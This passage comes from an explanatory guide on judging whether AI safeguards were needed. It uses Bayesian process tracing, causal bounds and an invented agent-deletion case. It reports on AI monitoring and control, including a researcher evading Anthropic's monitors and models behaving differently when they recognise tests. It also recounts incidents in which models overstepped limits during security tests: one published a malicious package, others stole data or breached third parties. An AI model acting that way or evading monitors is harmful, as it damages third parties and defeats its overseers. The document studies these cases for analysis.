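The tests differ in how probable the evidence is under each explanation, and a likelihood ratio compares those probabilities. The table below uses invented probabilities for the Larkfield evidence to show how each clue would change the estimate of an investigator who initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the reviewer stopped the deletion.

| Test and clue | Probability if the reviewer stopped it | Probability if the agent abandoned it | Belief if found | Belief if absent |
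|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind: reviewer refuses more than most | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop: reviewer opened the alert in time | 99% | 50% | 46% | 1% |
| Smoking gun: software blocked a deletion command | 30% | 0.5% | 96% | 23% |
| Doubly decisive: refusal came before the plan ended | 99% | 1% | 98% | 0.4% |

The numbers also help to explain a refinement in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (Mahoney, 2012). Mahoney argues that passing a hoop test supports an explanation more when the test is harder to pass, whereas methodologists had said that passing does little for an explanation. For example, if women have high status in the Indian state of Kerala, female literacy and survival should be high there. High rates of both are unusual in India, so finding them in Kerala is substantial evidence that women have high status there.

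Suppose Larkfield's reviewers were so slow that only 10 percent of them, rather than 50 percent, had opened the alert by the time an agent abandoned a deletion. Finding that this reviewer had opened it in time would then raise the investigator's belief from 30 to 81 percent. Mahoney makes the corresponding point that failing to find a smoking gun matters more when it would usually be there. If agents issued the command after 90 percent of refusals, its absence would reduce the investigator's belief to about 4 percent.

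Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, go further and consider the four categories unnecessary, because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree. They point out that in one published example of a smoking gun, the clue had a 20 percent probability if the favoured explanation was true and 5 percent if it was not. That ratio of 4 is far too low to settle the matter.

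### Updating on a clue

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an explanation are its probability divided by the probability of its rival. Suppose Larkfield has records of 200 earlier deletions that the agent prepared but did not carry out, and that reviewers stopped 60 of them. The prior probability that the reviewer stopped the deletion of Bookings is then 0.3, so the odds are 0.3 / 0.7.

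The investigator then finds the agent's closing message, which gives the reviewer's refusal as the reason for leaving Bookings in place. In Larkfield's records, the agent wrote such a message in 80 percent of the cases that reviewers stopped. It also did so in 10 percent of the cases it had already abandoned, because it sometimes composed the message from a log that included a late refusal. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8:

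0.3 / 0.7 × 8 = 3.43

Odds of 3.43 correspond to a probability of 3.43 / 4.43, or about 0.77. The reviewer probably stopped the deletion, but there is nearly a one-in-four chance that he didn't.

The evidence here is the fact that the agent wrote the message, which may or may not be true. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating all testimony this way and asking how likely the source would be to make the same statement if it were false. For example, a reviewer whose bonus depends on catching mistakes might say "I stopped it" whether or not they did.

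### Do not count one clue twice

Suppose the investigator also finds an incident ticket that lists the refusal as the reason the deletion didn't happen. Such tickets exist for 80 percent of the deletions that reviewers stopped and 10 percent of those the agent abandoned, so this clue also has a ratio of 8. Multiplying the two ratios gives 64, which raises the probability to 96 percent.

But if Larkfield's staff write these tickets by copying the agent's message, the ticket adds nothing and the probability should stay at 77 percent. The correct calculation uses the probability of the ticket *given that the message exists*:

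P(message and ticket | explanation) = P(message | explanation) × P(ticket | message, explanation)

In an intermediate case, some staff might read the transcript before they copy the message, so that a ticket follows 90 percent of accurate messages and 60 percent of inaccurate ones. The ticket then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability from 77 to 84 percent. The mistaken calculation reduced the chance that the agent had abandoned the plan from 23 percent to 4 percent, when it should have reduced it only to 16 percent.

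Evidence from different people isn't always independent. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an official who tells a researcher a story that a newspaper printed seven months earlier, and who may have learned it there. In a study of a Chilean tax reform, they combined statements from a former president and a finance ministry official into a single piece of evidence, because the two had presumably discussed what happened. Investigators of an AI incident should likewise find out which records draw on the same log.

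### Whether to use explicit numbers

Fairfield and Charman argue that explicit calculation makes researchers identify their evidence and consider specific rival explanations. The Chilean study shows why the rivals need to be specific. In 2005, Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that benefited the rich. Fairfield argues that it did so because the president had publicly challenged it over inequality during an election campaign. One piece of evidence was that the government had considered ending the subsidy several times before but gave up each time because the right resisted.

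One rival explanation was that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus. Fairfield and Charman judged this evidence about 1,000 times more probable under Fairfield's explanation than under that one, because the same institutions had existed during the earlier failures. Another rival explanation was that by 2005 wealthy voters had less to lose from the reform. They judged the same evidence only twice as probable under Fairfield's explanation as under this second rival. A researcher who compared Fairfield's explanation with "anything else" would have had no sensible way to choose between 1,000 and 2.

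The Larkfield investigators could make the same mistake with "the refusal did not stop it". The agent might have dropped the plan because its own checks found a problem, or because it received a notice that a human was reviewing the deletion. If the notice was the reason, oversight prevented the deletion even though the refusal didn't.

Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs proposed a more ambitious use of Bayes' rule in 2015. Their model combines clues from inside individual cases with data on how treatments and outcomes vary across many cases. For Larkfield, one calculation would use both the logs of a few incidents and the results of a trial. Fairfield and Charman welcome the shared framework but find the model unnecessarily complicated for explaining a single event.

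In *Updating Bayesian(s)*, Zaks (2020) is much more critical and concludes that Bayesian process tracing currently introduces more bias than it corrects. Zaks questions whether the method makes researchers engage with rival explanations, prevents confirmation bias, and makes the order of the evidence irrelevant. In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) reply that they understand the method very differently. They set out to clarify how to define mutually exclusive explanations, compare more than two of them, and revise an analysis as research continues.

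Both sides are partly right about whether the order of evidence matters. The rules of probability require the same answer whichever clue comes first, and Fairfield and Charman treat a different answer as a sign of a mistake. But people may still estimate the probabilities inconsistently. An investigator who interviews a confident reviewer before reading the transcript may interpret an ambiguous entry in the reviewer's favour. Larkfield could check for this by giving the evidence to two investigators in different orders.

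Arithmetic can also make weak evidence look strong. Three circumstantial clues with a ratio of 4 each would raise a 30 percent belief to 96 percent, even if none of them showed that the agent still intended to delete Bookings. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that numbers may give vague judgments "false precision". They suggest that decisive evidence should have a ratio of about 1,000, so the closing message, with a ratio of 8, would be far from decisive. They admit that the method takes a lot of work. Their analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than the original article, which also covered three other cases. They also found that a day or two of workshops was not enough to teach people to use the method.

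Choosing probabilities is easier for a company like Larkfield than for a historian of one tax reform, because Larkfield can count how often each clue appeared in earlier incidents with a known explanation. Those incidents may have been unusually easy to explain, however, so the investigator should try a range of values. With a prior of 0.3, a ratio of 3 gives a probability of 56 percent and a ratio of 20 gives 90 percent. The investigator can also publish the ratio and let readers choose their own prior. Someone who began at 10 percent would reach 47 percent after reading the closing message, and would reasonably remain unconvinced.

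Fairfield and Charman expect little benefit from the calculation when all the evidence strongly favours one explanation. If the software blocked a deletion command, the report can quote the log entry. Numbers are more useful when two investigators disagree, because they help the investigators see whether they differ over the prior or over a particular clue.

### Why an average does not settle a single case

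Process tracing can explain how one database survived, but IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide for evaluators, points out that the method cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. An average effect does not settle what caused a particular outcome, as the example of damage from delayed requests showed, though it does limit the possible explanations.

Suppose Larkfield randomly assigns a large number of tasks to review or no review. Good outcomes occur in 95 percent of the reviewed tasks and 80 percent of the unreviewed tasks. If a particular reviewed task ended well, the probability that review was the reason is between about 16 and 21 percent.

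We can see why by considering how each of 100 hypothetical tasks would have ended with and without review. The trial results are compatible with both columns of the table and with anything in between.

| | Review never does harm | Review does as much harm as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome either way | 80 | 75 |
| Good outcome only with review | 15 | 20 |
| Good outcome only without review | 0 | 5 |
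| Bad outcome either way | 5 | 0 |

In both columns, 95 tasks would end well with review and 80 without it. Review is responsible for 15 of the 95 good outcomes (15.8 percent) in the column without harm and 20 (21.1 percent) in the other. Review can't have saved more than 20 tasks, because only 20 would have ended badly without it.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. Let *x* mean that a task was reviewed, *x*′ that it was not, *y* that it ended well, and *y*′ that it ended badly. The *probability of necessity*, PN, is the probability that a reviewed task with a good outcome would have ended badly without review. If review is assigned at random, then

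max[0, P(*y*|*x*) − P(*y*|*x*′)] / P(*y*|*x*) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(*y*|*x*), P(*y*′|*x*′)] / P(*y*|*x*)

For Larkfield, the lower bound is (0.95 − 0.80) / 0.95, or 0.158, and the upper bound is 0.20 / 0.95, or 0.211. Tian and Pearl show that nobody can narrow these bounds without further information or assumptions. If review never turns a good outcome into a bad one, the probability is exactly 15.8 percent. A larger trial wouldn't establish that review never does this, because the counterfactual would still be unobserved.

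The probability is much smaller for rarer failures. In the example with delayed requests, review prevented between 12 and 20 damaging deletions per 10,000 requests. It was therefore responsible for at most about one in 500 good outcomes, and a company that credited its reviewers with every safe request would be wrong nearly every time.

In an ordinary deployment, staff usually choose which tasks to review, so the formula for random assignment doesn't apply. But Tian and Pearl show how to combine a trial with ordinary records. Suppose the trial established that 20 in 100 tasks would end badly without review. In normal operation, staff review 50 of every 100 tasks, and 46 of these end well, as do 49 of the 50 they don't review. So staff miss one of the 20 problem tasks and review the other 19. At most 4 of those 19 end badly, so review prevents between 15 and 19 bad outcomes. It is therefore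 responsible for 33 to 41 percent of the 46 good outcomes among reviewed tasks. The probability that review was responsible for a good outcome is higher than in the trial because staff are good at choosing which tasks to review.

These formulas assume two treatments and two outcomes. Larkfield might instead compare full review, a quick check and no review, and classify databases as intact, damaged or destroyed. Shu and Li (2026) proved the tightest possible bounds for any such set of discrete categories in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*.

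### How much intermediate steps can add

In *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2019) examined how much an investigator can narrow the range by confirming every step between the review and the good outcome. They assumed very favourable conditions, in which the treatment affects the outcome only through a known chain of steps, and experiments have measured how each step affects the next.

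One of their examples is a medicine that raises the share of healthy schoolchildren from one third to two thirds. If Ann took it and is healthy, the probability that the medicine was the reason is between 50 and 100 percent. Even if the process is divided into an unlimited number of steps that all work the same way, and every step went as expected for Ann, the lower bound rises only to 58 percent.

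For Larkfield's figures of 95 and 80 percent, the same kind of chain would narrow the range from 15.8–21.1 percent to 16.8–18.8 percent. A single well-chosen step can narrow it further. Suppose review works only through a full check of the agent's plan against the client's instructions. Reviewers do this check in 75 percent of reviewed tasks, regardless of the task's risk, and nobody does it in unreviewed tasks. Every fully checked task ends well, as do 80 percent of the rest.

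If the log shows a full check, the probability that review caused the good outcome is exactly 20 percent, because the check guaranteed success but 80 percent of such tasks would have succeeded without it. If the log shows no full check, the probability falls to zero. Dawid and colleagues prove that, given the trial's results, no evidence about intermediate steps can guarantee a probability higher than 20 percent, and they conclude that such evidence can provide hoop tests but not smoking guns.

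The full check adds little evidence that review saved a task. It took place in every task that review saved, but also in three quarters of the reviewed tasks that would have ended well anyway, so its likelihood ratio is only 1.33. The blocked deletion command in the Bookings incident had a ratio of 60 because it was evidence of what the agent would have done without the refusal, while the full check showed only that review had proceeded normally.

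How much an investigator learns from confirming a step also depends on which step it is. Dawid and colleagues imagine a row of 121 dominoes in which the first and last have fallen. Each domino that falls makes the next very likely to fall, and the probability that the first caused the last to fall is at least 46 percent. Learning that the second domino fell barely changes this bound, because it was already very likely to have fallen. Learning that the middle one fell raises the bound to just over 50 percent. Similarly, an investigator who already knows that the reviewer received an alert will learn little from a record that the alert appeared on the screen.

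The assumption that the treatment works through a single chain may not hold for real mechanisms. Review at Larkfield might also make the agent more cautious, which would improve outcomes without any full check. *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2017) notes that complete chains are not always a reasonable assumption. It shows that when some of the effect bypasses the intermediate step, using information about that step may produce a higher or lower upper bound than ignoring it. Researchers can calculate both and use the smaller. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explores how to tighten the bounds when researchers know only part of the causal structure.

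Dawid and colleagues find that it usually helps more to know the conditions under which a treatment works. Suppose 20 of every 100 Larkfield tasks involve a database with no written instructions. All 20 end badly without review, but 15 end well with it. The other 80 tasks end well either way. The overall success rates are still 95 percent with review and 80 percent without. But if a reviewed task ended well and its database had no instructions, review must have been the reason, whereas if the database had instructions, review made no difference. Larkfield could learn this by reporting its trial results separately for the two kinds of task.

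## Separate the mechanism from other safeguards

The Bookings example assumed that no other safeguard would have prevented the deletion, but most deployments have several. If the database also had a lock that rejected every deletion command, the reviewer's refusal would still have ended the agent's plan first, but Bookings would have survived even without the refusal. It is then unclear whether the reviewer *saved* the database, a puzzle philosophers call preemptive prevention.

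### The catcher and the wall

Michael McDermott published a well-known version of the puzzle in 1995, quoted in *Casting a Shadow on Lewis's Theory of Causation* (Sayan, 2019). Someone catches a cricket ball that was heading toward a solid brick wall with a window behind it. Did the catch prevent the ball from hitting the window? According to McDermott, nearly everyone first says no, because the wall would have stopped the ball anyway. He then points out that the catcher and the wall together protected the window, and asks which of them did it. Nearly everyone now chooses the catcher, because the ball never reached the wall. McDermott accepts this second answer.

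In 2000 John Collins replaced the wall with a second catcher, whose hand is just behind the first catcher's. Collins credits the first catcher with saving the window in this version, but thinks the wall in McDermott's version makes the catch irrelevant. Sayan agrees about the wall, because he thinks the window was never in real danger. But when he imagines two parallel walls, he thinks the one the ball hits clearly prevents the damage.

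| What stops the ball | What is behind it | Did the first one save the window? |
|---|---|---|
| A catcher | A wall | McDermott: yes. Collins and Sayan: no |
| A catcher | A second catcher | Collins: yes |
| A wall | A second wall | Sayan: yes |

Sayan's two verdicts are hard to reconcile, because a wall protects the window equally well whether it stands behind a hand or behind another wall. Collins's verdicts are easier to defend. A second catcher might miss the ball, so the first catch removed some danger, but a brick wall would stop the ball anyway, so a catch in front of it removes none. Among safeguards, a lock that is always on is like the wall, and a second reviewer who might be absent is like the second catcher.

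Some philosophers doubt that prevention is causation. Hitchcock (2007) classes it as a "parasitic" kind of dependence that differs from standard examples of causation, and takes no position on whether it qualifies. One reason for doubt is that catching a ball before it hits a window leaves the window as it was. Investigators face a similar problem in practice, because a database that a reviewer saved from damage looks the same as one that was never in danger.

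### Acting and being needed

These philosophers agree that the catcher stopped the ball and that the wall would have stopped it otherwise. Anyone writing a deployment report can therefore avoid the argument over the word "prevented" by reporting separately whether a safeguard acted and whether it was needed. A safeguard *acted* if it stopped the harmful action. It was *needed* if the harm would have happened without it, with everything else left in place.

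If a reviewer rejects an action that a working lock would have blocked anyway, the review wasn't needed to prevent the harm. Review can also prevent harm without the reviewer doing anything. For example, an agent at Larkfield might drop a plan that would destroy the database because it receives a notice that a human will review the plan. The reviewer may never open the request, but without review the database would have been lost.

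Two safeguards can each be unnecessary even though the company needs at least one of them. David Lewis's *Causation As Influence* (2000) discusses this as redundant causation, in which either of two things would have been enough, so the outcome depends on neither. A manager who considers each safeguard separately could correctly conclude that Larkfield would be fine without the reviewer, and then conclude the same about the lock. If he then removed both, the next such deletion would succeed.

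In Anthropic's planted-command test, the classifier alone stopped 800 dangerous commands, the human testers alone stopped 6, and both stopped 137. If a company put the testers before the classifier, the testers would refuse 143 dangerous commands, and the company could truthfully report that number. But the classifier would have blocked 137 of them anyway, so the testers would be needed for only 6. If the company put the classifier first, the same testers would refuse only those 6.

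How often a safeguard acts therefore depends on its place in the sequence. In either order, the testers were needed 6 times and the classifier 800 times, assuming the testers would make the same decisions in both positions. But people who know that a classifier will check their work may pay less attention, in which case adding a second safeguard weakens the first.

### Why the risk from Anthropic's models was low

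Nobody can count catastrophes this way, so claims about preventing them depend on an argument about each layer of protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains such an argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

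Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. If a model did attempt something catastrophic, monitoring and blocking would provide a further layer of protection. Anthropic thinks these measures are "likely" to mitigate harm from misalignment that it already knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. It thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to mitigate harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment, the case in which its assessment of its models would have failed most badly.

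In October, METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitors.

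METR's access was limited too. Jurkovic and colleagues based their "relatively lightweight" review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the document, so they could judge whether the argument supported its conclusion but could not test the monitors. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR's conclusions did not change, though METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. METR's view that limited capability was the main protection is an informed judgment based on a document, and nobody has measured how much each layer contributed.

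The distinction matters because a model's limited capability may not last. Sayan makes a similar point by replacing the wall in the window example with a military tank. A catcher in front of the tank deserves no credit for stopping a ball, but would deserve credit for stopping a bullet that could pierce the tank. Similarly, monitors that were unnecessary for a weak model could become essential for a stronger one, even if the monitors don't change.

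The invented figures below show why we can learn so little about the safeguards from the overall level of risk. Each risk is the product of the three probabilities above it.

| | Limited capability protects us | Safeguards protect us |
|---|---|---|
| Model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it | 2% | 80% |
| It would try, if it could | 10% | 10% |
| Safeguards would fail to stop it | 50% | 1.25% |
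| **Risk now** | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| **Risk from a successor that certainly could** | 5% | 0.125% |

The current risk is one in a thousand in both columns, so a period without a catastrophe would be equally likely under either explanation and would not help decide between them. If limited capability was the main protection, the successor's risk is 40 times higher than under the other explanation. Even the 5 percent figure assumes that the safeguards work as well against the stronger model as against the current one, which may be optimistic.

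Good behaviour in tests can be equally uninformative. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. A misaligned model that knew it was being watched might pass, just as a well-aligned one would. The more often models recognise tests, the closer the likelihood ratio of a pass gets to 1.

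There is already some reason to doubt that the limits on capability will last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers a different section, on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data for this review. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the ability to speed up AI research. Crossing that threshold would not mean that the models could cause a catastrophe undetected, because evading monitors is a different ability. But it would be a reason not to assume that the next model will have the same limits.

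### Project Vend and changes made together

A company can also introduce several changes at once, so that there is no period when only one of them is in place. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a low-stakes example, in which Anthropic and a partner, Andon Labs, had an AI agent named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, and employees goaded it into selling goods at a substantial loss. In the second phase, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

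The second phase included an oversight mechanism, a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash that set targets for Claudius and ruled on its requests to treat customers leniently. But Anthropic and Andon Labs changed much else:

- Claudius moved from the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5.
- It received a customer database, a web browser, and inventory records that always showed what each item had cost.
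- New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a product.
- A separate agent took over custom merchandise such as T-shirts.
- The business expanded to New York and London.

There was no clean break between the phases, because the developers kept revising the system.

After the CEO agent arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. The agent also refused more than 100 requests for leniency. These figures are misleading on their own, because the CEO approved about eight times as many requests as it refused. Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the entire revenue from a sale. For example, if the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $5 and 10 refunds of $20, the total cost would have been $700. With 20 discounts and 30 refunds, the cost would still be $700.

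Anthropic counts the new procedures among its most effective changes. It concludes that the CEO "wasn't much help" and may have been a hindrance, perhaps because the CEO ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Anthropic also credits better prompts and mentions that employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. The table compares what some of these explanations predict with what happened.

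| Explanation | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing procedures | Higher prices and longer quoted delivery times | Both |
| CEO agent | Frequent refusals and fewer concessions overall | Few refusals; fewer discounts but more refunds and credits |
| Newer models | Better results after each switch of model, with other things unchanged | Other things changed too |
| Tired customers | Fewer attempts to get deals; new customers would still succeed | Employees lost interest; journalists testing the system in their own newsroom still got free items |

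The procedures have the best support. Newer models might also have set higher prices, but longer delivery times would be expected from an agent that had started checking them, and tired customers would not cause them. How much profit the procedures added is still unknown. Anthropic says the research tools "helped a lot as well", and the procedures and tools may have depended on each other, since an instruction to check prices achieves little without a way to look them up.

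When changes depend on each other, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. Suppose the shop loses $200 a week with neither the tools nor the procedures, loses $150 with either one alone, and earns $100 with both. Removing either one would then cost $250 a week, so the two appear to be worth $500, although together they added only $300. When safeguards duplicate each other, their separate contributions add up to less than their combined effect. The testers and the classifier together stopped 943 planted commands, but the number that would have got through without the testers plus the number that would have got through without the classifier is only 806.

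The evidence against the CEO is weaker than Anthropic's wording might suggest. The CEO could have been useful even though it refused few requests, if having to ask first led Claudius to propose fewer discounts. But better prompts or tired customers could also explain the fall in discounts. Without a period in which only the CEO was missing, the data can't show whether the business improved because of the CEO or, as Anthropic suggests it may have, in spite of it.

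Individual incidents are easier to explain. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to proceed. Another employee then told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and the CEO cancelled the plan. The warning clearly stopped the plan, and it was probably needed, because the agents would have gone ahead without it unless another colleague had objected before anyone signed, which might have happened.

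On another occasion, Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ people, Claudius backed down and added that the CEO would have had to approve the job anyway. This case resembles McDermott's puzzle, with the colleague as the catcher and the CEO as whatever stood behind. Whether the colleague was needed depends on whether the CEO would have refused. The CEO had approved about eight in nine requests for leniency towards customers. Those were a different kind of request, but the figure gives little reason to think the CEO could be relied on to refuse this one.

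### Test one layer at a time

As when tracing a single incident, an investigator starts with the rival explanations and what each predicts. Here the rivals include every other safeguard and the possibility that there was no danger. If two explanations predict the same records, collecting more of those records won't distinguish them, so the investigator needs to change something in the deployment.

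The stakes at the shop were low enough that Anthropic could have switched the CEO off for comparison, using it in only one city or in randomly chosen weeks. The company did let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try both the first-phase and second-phase systems, which was a good way to test how the shop coped with people who had not yet grown bored with it. But even a perfect comparison of those systems would measure the combined effect of all the changes, including the CEO.

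Larkfield could check every request against every safeguard, including requests that an earlier safeguard has refused. This would not remove protection from any database, whereas switching off review for important databases would be unsafe. If the reviewer refused a deletion, the software would still check whether the lock would have rejected the command, without running it. Over time, the records would show how many dangerous requests each safeguard stops alone and how many both stop, and therefore how often each is needed. They would not measure deterrence, because the agent would still know about the reviewer.

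A layer of safeguards sometimes goes missing by accident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, which the company had not noticed earlier and which affected its rating for chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another disclosed lapse, in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Treated as a natural experiment, an uneventful gap is weak evidence that the missing layer was unnecessary, because there may have been no serious attempt during that time, or only the missing monitor may have been able to record one.

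Changing a safeguard can be more informative than removing it. Lewis proposed that one event causes another if altering the first in various ways would alter the second. Sayan illustrates this with a case from Jonathan Schaffer, in which a major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" and the soldiers charge. If the major had shouted "Take cover!" instead, the soldiers would have taken cover. A different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing, so the major's order was the cause. Larkfield could use the same test if a classifier and a reviewer both refused a request at the same moment. Engineers would change one verdict at a time in a copy of the system and see which change alters the software's response.

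Sayan's puzzle shows how this test can mislead. Two upright boards stand one behind the other in sunlight, and the front board blocks all the light that would otherwise reach the rear one. The front board therefore casts the shadow on the ground behind them. But making the rear board taller would lengthen that shadow, so Lewis's test counts both boards as causes. Similarly, Larkfield might find that extending its lock to more databases reduces losses. That would be a good reason to extend it, but it wouldn't change the fact that the reviewer stopped the Bookings deletion.

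A limit on a model's capability is harder to vary, because researchers can't temporarily make the model more capable. They can instead substitute a more capable adversary. METR (2026), in its June progress report, describes a researcher who played this role inside Anthropic and got past the company's monitors with modest effort, although METR judged that current models would find this very hard.

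## Re-run the AI system from a point in the record

An investigator can often test whether one factor affected an AI agent's behaviour by re-running the agent with that factor changed. A language model produces each step from the text it has received so far, which includes its instructions, its own earlier reasoning and the results its tools returned. If an organisation has saved that text and still has the model, the investigator can load the record up to a chosen moment, make the change and let the model continue. Researchers call this *resampling*. The output varies from run to run, so they repeat it many times and count how often each outcome occurs.

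Resampling could show whether the agent would have dropped the deletion without the reviewer's refusal, a question the Bookings records left open. Suppose Larkfield's engineers restore a copy of the system to its state at 14:05, remove the refusal and run the agent 100 times. It drops the plan in 70 runs and issues the deletion command in 30. If a refusal always prevents the deletion, there is about a 30 percent chance that this one was needed. That estimate applies to this incident, with its exact history, whereas Larkfield's records of earlier deletions give only an average over different cases.

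### Four incidents and two scans

In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation that used resampling to examine how its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Nor did the prompts specify which systems were off limits. There were four incidents:

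- **Claude Mythos 5** read that an employee of the fictional company would install a Python package that did not yet exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7**, in four separate runs, found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In the most aggressive run it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
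- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped after recognising that the company was real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, as it did on seven later attempts. The model then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

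Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, when it searched about 141,000 transcripts after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It relied on an AI agent for the search so that it could disclose the incidents quickly, but the agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The missed transcripts included the Opus 4.6 incident from January.

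Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, for Claude to review. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is encouraging, but a scan that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and the people who designed this scan already knew what the four looked like.

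### How the explanation changed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) explained that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped after realising its target was real, but cautioned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

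The main evidence was the models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes between actions. Mythos 5's reasoning contained evidence for both sides. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet established whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real, and said it was resampling the models to find out. In September it concluded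 that it should not have made such strong claims in July "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic tested how Mythos 5 interpreted evidence by showing fresh copies of the model the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1 percent that way. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model could ignore the issue, as it did for 27 percent of the outputs. But it had described the other 72 percent as part of the simulation, so the context had evidently changed its interpretation.

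### What the re-runs of Mythos 5 support

If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the systems were simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by re-running the model from action 67 of 1,881, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. Researchers added signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate information, to the tool outputs and let the model continue for five turns. They tested a blunter notice in the same way, and also inserted reminders about the scope of the task close to harmful actions.

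| Change to the record | Result | Causal claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that the system is real | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%; actions outside the sandbox stayed near 45% | The signs changed what the model wrote, with no detectable effect on what it did |
| Notice that a host is on the public internet and is not a replica | Attempts to upload by the original route fell to 0% | An unambiguous notice at this point would have prevented the upload by that route |
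| Reminder of scope, immediately before the model's next turn | Model stopped in 90% of re-runs, against 0% with no reminder | The reminder causes the model to stop |
| Same reminder, three turns earlier | Model stopped in 40% | Intervening activity weakens the reminder |

The first result counts heavily against the simple form of the July explanation. But a model can write that a system might be real and still treat a simulation as far more likely. After some re-runs, Anthropic also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 17 percent of re-runs with the realistic signs and 10 percent without them, a difference small enough to be chance. In the second result, the notice stopped the upload, which shows that information about reality could change the model's behaviour. The model may therefore have gone ahead as long as it had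 any excuse to keep believing it was in a simulation, which would still be reckless.

The second result also shows less than it appears to. The notice closed one route to real harm, but in 22 percent of the re-runs with the notice, the model still pursued the plan by searching for a simulated place to upload the package.

The reminder gives the clearest evidence about individual runs. No re-run stopped without it, so when a re-run stopped after receiving it, the reminder was almost certainly the reason. The share of re-runs that stopped fell from 90 percent to 55 percent after one intervening turn, 45 percent after two and 40 percent after three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

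The July post suggests that a prompt with a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet in the first place. The re-runs can't settle that. An opening instruction would often have been hundreds of turns back by the time the harmful actions began, so it might have had little force. But the model would have read it before it had any plan to persist with. Testing the suggestion properly would require running the whole exercise from the beginning.

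### The other models had different reasons

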